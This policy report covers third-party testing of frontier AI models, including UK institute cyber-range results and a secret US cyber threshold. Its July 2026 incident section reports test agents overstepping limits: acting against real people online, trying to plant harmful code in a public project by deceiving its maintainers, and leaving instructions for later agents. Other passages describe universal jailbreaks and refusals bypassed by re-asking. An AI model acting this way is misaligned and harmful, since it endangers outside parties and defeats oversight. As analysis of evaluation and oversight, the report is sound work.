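Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer make a specific safety claim, the assessor try to confirm or refute it, and the public see the result. An assessor could refute the claim that "Alder breaks into the test network less than half the time with a budget of 50 million tokens", but "Alder is safe to release" is too vague to test.

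### Approval before release

Approval regulation gives the outside judgement its greatest force, since a company may not sell a product until a regulator is satisfied with the evidence. *Certified Safe* adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a high compute threshold applies for permission, with a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities, and agreed security measures.
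2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments while the regulator verifies them and compares the results with the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for release and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

The developer still does much of the testing, but a regulator now helps choose what to test for. In the 1937 case, a regulator with this power could have included toxicity.

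The paper names five difficulties with banning models until they are approved. A company might use an unapproved model internally, a compute threshold might fail to exclude safe models, and the regulator might slow useful innovation. The regulator would also need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each, and neither exists yet for AI. For most dangers, today's tests are therefore not good enough to support such a ban, although the same process could work now with lighter consequences.

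Aviation also shows the danger of a regulator delegating too much of its checking to the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee that investigated the crashes criticised the conflicts of interest in this system of delegation.

### Objections to outside testing

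There may be too few qualified people. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or two person-years, to examine four questions at one company. If 20 frontier models a year each needed that much work, it would take 40 full-time evaluators. That is a small number for an industry of this size, but AI companies want people with the same skills and can pay them more. A compute filter and cheap screening tests would reduce the load. Rules on moving between jobs, such as the cooling-off periods already in OpenAI's protocols, could limit conflicts of interest, but strict rules would also shrink the pool of candidates.

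In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem. She values outside evaluators but thinks it is too early to speak of "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and without a standard an auditor can offer only an opinion. The objection is strongest for loss of control, which is her subject. Cyber tests have clearer tasks and outcomes, so accreditation could begin there, while evaluators of other risks publish as much of their evidence as possible.

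Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. Even so, METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Working on the company's premises and equipment reduces the risk, but it also lets the company control the evaluator's tools and physical access, which makes the evaluator somewhat less independent.

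Evaluators may also be too close to the companies they check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails on independence, staffing and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR.

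METR's published work counts against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey poorly suited to the question. METR's November finding on the early-warning threshold was also unwelcome. But outsiders can't see which questions an evaluator avoided for fear of losing access, and METR has acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies shaped its early-2026 exercise.

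A law could remove the main cause of that fear by making access a right instead of a favour. The regulator could then collect a levy from developers, choose the assessor and pay it a fixed fee, as the researchers did with the auditors in Gujarat. An assessor would keep its access and income even if it reported a score above the line.

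## What testing by the UK and US institutes has shown

Neither the British nor the American institute has a legal right of access like that, but both have tested frontier models from several companies. In 2025, the California working group hoped the institutes' testing would help show which evaluations are reliable enough to use in law. The institutes have published much more since, although most of the detailed results for named models come from the British institute and concern hacking.

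### The first joint tests and the 2025 trends report

On April 2, 2024, the two institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and access to models. They published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19 of that year and one of OpenAI's o1 on December 18, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Both models are long out of date, so the scores matter less now than the precedent of two governments examining the same model before its release and publishing what they found.

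In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. Testers normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. The table shows how the best results changed.

| Ability | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
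| Simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Length of hacking task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |

The self-copying result, which sounds the most alarming, came from tasks that were simpler than the real actions. Models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

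In biology, experts scored 44% on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, while the best models scored about 83%. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but had trouble joining them in the right order. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, beginners could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence that the model caused their success, because determined people may both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues' randomised trial, which found no clear benefit, is better evidence of whether models help.

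A regulator could not have used the trends report to decide which models to cover. AISI said it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. It left names out of some comparisons and kept the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. Its 2026 cyber tests were more useful to a regulator because they named the models.

### Simulated networks in 2026

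Most of AISI's best-known results come from two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. According to The Decoder, the AI agent starts without login details and has to work its way to a protected database. "Zero Energy", a much harder range, came into use in November. The table lists complete takeovers in the order AISI reported them.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
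|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of its ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that GPT-5.5 was the second. GPT-5.5 completed the range twice, and a difference of one completion is no evidence that either model was better. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's April comparison, completed the range in none of its ten attempts, but even that gap could be luck. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and three of their 20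 attempts succeeded, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time.

The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of complete takeovers. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A law that counted only complete takeovers would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that never got past the first machine.

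In July, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. On "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed somewhat.

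They were also much cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek figure overstates its price advantage, because the model got less far through the range than the others. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model on such tasks about 45 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5.

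In a joint assessment of Kimi K3, also published in July, the British and American institutes concluded that the Chinese model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, but they called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had said it would release the model's weights at the end of July, and AISI planned to test the model after that on the same basis as the other open-weight models.

### Zero Energy

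Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the models to find, so they had to find their own way through a network that followed many standard defensive practices.

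GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. Twelve successes in a row show that the ability is reliable, but they do not prove that the model never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. News coverage concentrated on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that some of this coverage compared the time taken to complete the range with the five months people had spent building it.

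AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

The result has several important limits:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not show what an ordinary user could do.
- The network had automatic defences, but no security team watched it or responded. The test therefore cannot show whether the models would escape detection.
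- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A small network offers fewer ways in, but it is also easier to search.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

The set-up error matters most for a law. These runs provide enough evidence for a threshold of "taking over a hardened network after gaining a foothold", but not for one of "breaking into a hardened network from outside". AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

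The models also had no internet access, which made the test harder, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt but might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### The same tasks for every company

Developers test their own models with different tasks, budgets and tools, so a regulator can't directly compare the scores in their system cards. AISI gives the same tasks to models from different companies. A law could therefore cover any model that is clearly more capable than those already on the market, using AISI's earlier results as the baseline.

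A law might cover any model that completes more steps of "The Last Ones" than the best model already released. In April 2026, when Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, that law would have covered Mythos Preview. But once companies could freely sell a model that averaged 22 steps, the law would not cover a second model with the same ability, even though it would be just as dangerous. The law could avoid this by using a fixed reference point, such as the ability Mythos Preview showed in April 2026, and covering every later model that matches it, including cheap open-weight ones.

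This works only while the reference model remains available, because testers have to run it on every replacement test. The regulator would need a right to keep using reference models after their developers retire them.

AISI's results are not perfectly comparable with one another either. Its score for Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking tasks was 73% in its first report and 68.6% in its comparison with GPT-5.5. A difference that size could come from a change in the tasks or from chance, but it would matter to a company close to a legal threshold. AISI has also published results on the Zero Energy range only for OpenAI's models so far, though it expects to test other companies' models in future (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Until then, results on this range can't show whether OpenAI is ahead.

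When models complete a range every time, they can still be compared on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 64% less time and 61% less money than GPT-6 Astra. These figures are useful for assessing danger because more people can afford a cheaper attack. They would make a poor legal trigger on their own, since developers set the prices and could raise them to avoid the trigger.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

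In its trends report, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months or faster. By May 2026, it was reporting a doubling "every few months" and said the pace had increased.

The difference matters when planning reviews of a threshold. Suppose the best models can do hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and a law's stricter duties begin at eight hours, which is two doublings away. If each doubling takes eight months, models will reach the threshold in 16 months, and an annual review will come in time. If each takes four months, models will reach it in eight months, before the review is complete.

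Even specialists can badly underestimate how fast models improve. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", but models solved it the first time AISI used it. An agency that started building a harder test only after models had mastered the current one would have had no suitable test for about five months. It would be safer to have the next test under construction at all times.

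Abilities can also improve between releases. In one experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed only about 13% of the tokens that a basic version used to reach a 25% success rate. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in May 2026, is another example. A threshold applied only on the day of release would miss both kinds of change.

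The gap between closed and open-weight models also limits the time available to respond to a test result. If the result leads a company to restrict a closed model, that protects the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things. With a gap of four to seven months, an agency that took three months to test a model and reach a decision would leave defenders one to four months to prepare. AISI warns, though, that the gap it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

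### Measuring safeguards as well as ability

AISI also tests how hard it is to get dangerous help from the public version of a model, which a capability score doesn't measure. It looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or structuring requests that get past a model's safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found at least one universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

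Safeguards still vary in strength. For two leading models released six months apart, AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The first model took ten minutes with a trick that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI often found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily.

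More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. In data from a public competition to attack AI systems, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The rest depended largely on how much effort each company had put into its defences.

A rule could use both measurements by allowing a model over the capability threshold to go on general sale only if a team of experts fails to find a universal jailbreak in, say, 40 hours. That would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards. But the time it takes to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to how long the safeguards will last, since anyone can copy a jailbreak once it has been published. In February 2026, AISI also described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a less meaningful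 measure. The rule would therefore have to require repeat tests and quick repairs of any weaknesses.

Such a rule would not work for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. Sometimes they don't have to remove anything. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

### Checking OpenAI's own rating

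"Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. One criterion for hacking is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. In its system card of November 17, 2026, OpenAI said both GPT-6.2 models met the "Critical" threshold. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security professionals.

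Zero Energy matches that criterion fairly closely, because the network was hardened and had no planted route. AISI said its results supported the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A useful model for a law is to have the company decide which level its product has reached and a public body check the decision with a test the company did not design.

This was an easy case, however. OpenAI had already given its model the highest rating, which brings extra costs, so it had little reason to exaggerate. An outside check would matter more if a company rated a dangerous model too low. AISI would then have to contradict a company it depends on for access to the next model. A regulator deciding whether a model may go on sale would also need the findings before launch. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13 but published its results on December 1, two weeks after the launch.

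Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its results add something that Zero Energy could not show. The table compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware, easy targets | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware, medium targets | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware, hard targets | 17% | 39% |
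| Real software and hardware, elite targets | 0% | 0% |

Both testers found the newer model much more capable than the older one. But on Zero Energy the success rate went from zero to 100%, so a regulator who relied on complete takeovers alone would have had no warning. Irregular's graded tests showed that the older model already had some of the relevant skills and that the newer one still failed on the hardest targets. A threshold for drastic measures could use an all-or-nothing range, but an early-warning threshold needs a test on which models can partly succeed.

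### The incident of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's testing systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an AI agent trying to complete its task went beyond what the test allowed and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

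AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several of the actions had come close to succeeding.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs belonged to Mythos 5, about 21% of AISI's 43 runs with that model. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another and the task was unusual in ways that made the behaviour more likely. One agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used.

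AISI traced the incident partly to choices in its own test design:

- It had given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Both were standard in its cyber tests, and it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.
- The task was very hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.
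- Nobody had told the agents to limit how they used the internet or not to deceive people. AISI had not thought this necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.
- No monitoring system watched the runs as they happened. The agents' actions had begun on July 25, three days before general security monitoring raised the alarm.

Staff stopped every run within an hour of seeing the alert. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of receiving it by default. It is adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also began searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On October 1 it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

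The institute investigated the incident itself first, but said it intended METR to review it independently. When it disclosed the incident, the two organisations were still working out the scope of that review. The review would set a useful precedent, since a government body that tests other organisations' models also needs someone to check its own work.

AISI has also turned the incident into a simulated test, which is a safer way to study the problem and lets it compare models under the same conditions. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

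The incident shows that a law requiring capability tests has to balance safety against accuracy. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools, which also allows it to do the most damage. Tighter controls make the test safer but may lower the score. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, and the models still succeeded, but a weaker model might have failed because it couldn't download a tool that any attacker could. The law should set minimum rules for containing a model during a test and settle in advance who is responsible if a test harms someone.

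The incident also shows that official results need checking for set-up errors. AISI disclosed at least three such errors in 2026: the hacking task that was impossible to solve, the faulty instructions in July, and the extra access in Zero Energy. This openness is a good reason to trust AISI, but a company facing strict duties because of an official score should be able to see the test conditions and ask for a second test.

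### Access that others can withdraw

The institutes have gained access to more companies through voluntary agreements. AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. The US Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same month, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that the details of these agreements later disappeared from the department's website. The public therefore can't easily check what the companies promised.

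The arrangement came under strain in September, after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from AISI (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). It wanted American officials to review new models first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

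The American position makes some sense, because a model that can break into hardened networks is dangerous in anyone's hands, and a government may want to protect its own systems first. But after a long delay, AISI would be testing models that were already on sale, and its findings could no longer affect their release.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 10 to 13, which is consistent with the report.

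Even a short interruption shows the risk of tying a law to tests that depend on voluntary cooperation. If stricter duties apply only to models that AISI has found dangerous, a company can avoid them by not submitting its model, and a foreign government can keep a model out of testing by asking the company not to submit it. The published record also leaves out models that AISI could not test, so when AISI describes a model as the first to complete a range, it can only mean the first among those it could test.

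A legislator could reverse the incentive by treating an untested model as dangerous. Any model above the compute line would face the stricter duties until a recognised tester found it to be below the capability threshold, so Alder's developer would want a test as soon as possible. The rule would need a time limit to be fair, because the tester might be short of staff. For example, if the developer offered full access and the institute did not finish within six weeks, the duties could lapse until it did.

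## The US institute and the classified cyber threshold

The US government already has a threshold based on a dangerous-capability test, but the test is secret and companies can choose whether to take part. President Trump ordered the threshold's creation on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and does not mention the Commerce Department's AI testing institute.

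### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up this process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination in consultation with other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
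3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the partners that will get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot rely on the order to challenge the decision.

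The director's "determination" could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model exceeds it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the final decision on each model, as do most other commentators.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. The article also points out that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. A company could give a model to the government in September and to partners in October, then never release it to the public, without departing from the order.

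An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony because he thought it might slow American companies down, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His AI adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

As written, the order attaches only mild consequences to a model being covered. It uses the test result mainly to give defenders a head start, and another section directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A low cut-off would be reasonable for consequences this mild, but not if the government also uses the result to keep a product off the market.

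Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a company's model can be given the label even if the company refuses to join the programme. This is true of a model on public sale, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. For an unreleased model, the agency first needs access, so a company can avoid a label before release by not submitting the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

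The threshold also covers only hacking. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not be covered. The order has no compute threshold that developers could use to work out which models to submit, so they have to ask the government or guess.

### What the public does not know

The government has not published the test's tasks or its cut-off. It also has not disclosed how many attempts and tokens a model gets or whether the model's safeguards are on, and any of these conditions could determine which models are covered. It has not said how often the test might misclassify a model or whether a developer can appeal.

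Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House reviewed it with a larger group of companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to people briefed on those meetings, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the last two terms have no clear definition.

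If that account is right, officials have to judge whether a model is state-of-the-art as well as what it can do, so the rule is not a pure capability threshold. Like the moving threshold Cohere suggested, the rule could stop covering models with a dangerous level of ability once newer models had overtaken them.

The exclusion of open models creates a larger gap. Reviewing a model before release is especially valuable when its developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Some people in the industry expect the exclusion to help companies trying to catch up by giving them fewer hurdles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have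 government approval.

During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework would partly address the risk that a company uses a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has checked it. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing that late would better reflect what customers will get, but the company may already have been using earlier versions internally for months.

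The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response was 132 pages, almost completely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

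In a letter of October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31, a draft executive order from May, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption for classified information. But in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that the government did not have to broadcast everything unclassified, which suggests the framework was not classified at the time. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise.

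### Interventions in June and July

The government began restricting models well before the framework was ready. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to that model and the closely related Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models for all users. A company that can't reliably check the nationality of millions of users may have no other way to comply. Access returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

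OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had shown officials "our plans and the models' capabilities" and was limiting the launch at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

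In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies got early access to the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved AI releases, as reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Critics with very different politics consider this a licensing system in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's public explanation mentions a government request but no threat. But the government had forced a competitor's product off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good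 reason to think refusing would hurt its business.

### Whether test results lay behind these decisions

There is no public evidence that a score on the NSA's benchmark led to any of these decisions. The export controls came 10 days after the order and 50 days before the benchmark was due. They also rested on separate legal powers, so the government did not need to find that Fable 5 was a covered frontier model to impose them.

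The reported reasons also suggest that the trigger was not a capability score. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Finding a jailbreak may well involve testing, but it does not measure how good the model is at hacking. If the jailbreak was the main reason, the relevant evidence would have been how reliably it worked, what help it gave attackers, and whether Anthropic had fixed it by July 1.

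The link to capability is somewhat stronger for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do. The government's index also lists messages identifying partners cleared for early access to a "covered model". The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so it may well have concerned GPT-5.6. But the index does not name the model, and whoever compiled it in October may have applied the "covered model" label, which came later, to an earlier decision.

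GPT-5.6 Sol later failed on AISI's Zero Energy range, but the government may still have been right to worry in June, because the model might have done well on the NSA's test. Outsiders can conclude little from a published score like this one without knowing where the secret threshold lies.

A short public notice could have addressed much of this without revealing any test tasks. It could have named the model, the ability that caused concern, the agency that ran the test, and whether the result was clearly over the threshold or close to it. A second notice in July could have stated whether the restriction ended because Anthropic had changed the model, new tests had lowered the estimate of danger, or officials had changed their minds.

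A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the government acted arbitrarily and only after the launch. The article notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress agrees that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It still wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, because the Trump administration has a history of using federal power against its opponents and was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Unless the government publishes its reasons, outsiders could not tell a sound security decision from retaliation.

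### The US institute's position

The order gives the Commerce Department's institute no role of its own. NIST, the institute's parent body, is one of several offices that the lead agencies must consult. This is surprising because the institute has experience testing models before release. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release, but did not require it to publish anything.

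Days after Trump signed the order, reports emerged that the administration had asked the institute to stop issuing public assessments of models. Hickok saw this as extending the order's secrecy to a civilian body with a public mission. By August, members of Congress were asking why the assessments had stopped. In November, the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

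Yet in July, AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3. There are at least three ways to reconcile this with the reported halt:

- The request may have covered only reports that the American institute issued itself, leaving the British free to publish joint work.
- Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model, especially as the assessment found that it trailed the leading American ones.
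- The halt may have taken effect gradually, after staff had finished work already under way.

The public record doesn't show which is right. The halt doesn't cover all of the institute's work. It is still taking comments on NIST's draft guidance about uplift studies, so the public can still see some of its work on how to test models, but not its findings about particular American models.

The institute's leadership has been unstable too. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also serves as acting director. According to AP, two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute, so the claim is credible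 but unconfirmed. Reuters had reported in October that institute officials were to move to the White House.

Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Others feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes that risk harder to manage than a formal one would, because Congress may not know who saw a result first or asked for changes. If the institute published its original findings and any later corrections, readers could at least see what had changed.

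Unpublished tests might still help the NSA choose a threshold or warn a company about a dangerous model. But they can't show other legislators which evaluations deserve trust, which is what the California working group hoped for. A state official can compare a company's results with AISI's published ones, but not with secret American ones.

### Arguments for and against a secret test

Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat, because a developer that doesn't know the tasks can't train its model to fail them. Hickok, a critic of the order, acknowledges that a classified benchmark also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Publishing a task based on an unrepaired flaw in real software could help attackers exploit it.

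These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but they apply less well to other parts of the process.

| What the government could keep secret | Main benefit of secrecy | Main cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers can't train for them, and attackers learn less | Outsiders can't find broken or unrealistic tasks |
| Cut-off score | Developers can't aim just below it | Companies can't plan, and nobody can check that it applies equally to all |
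| Testing conditions and error rates | Little, if a summary leaves out the tasks | Nobody outside can judge how often the test is wrong |
| Names of covered models | Adversaries may not learn about a powerful unreleased model | The public can't tell whether a restriction followed from a test |
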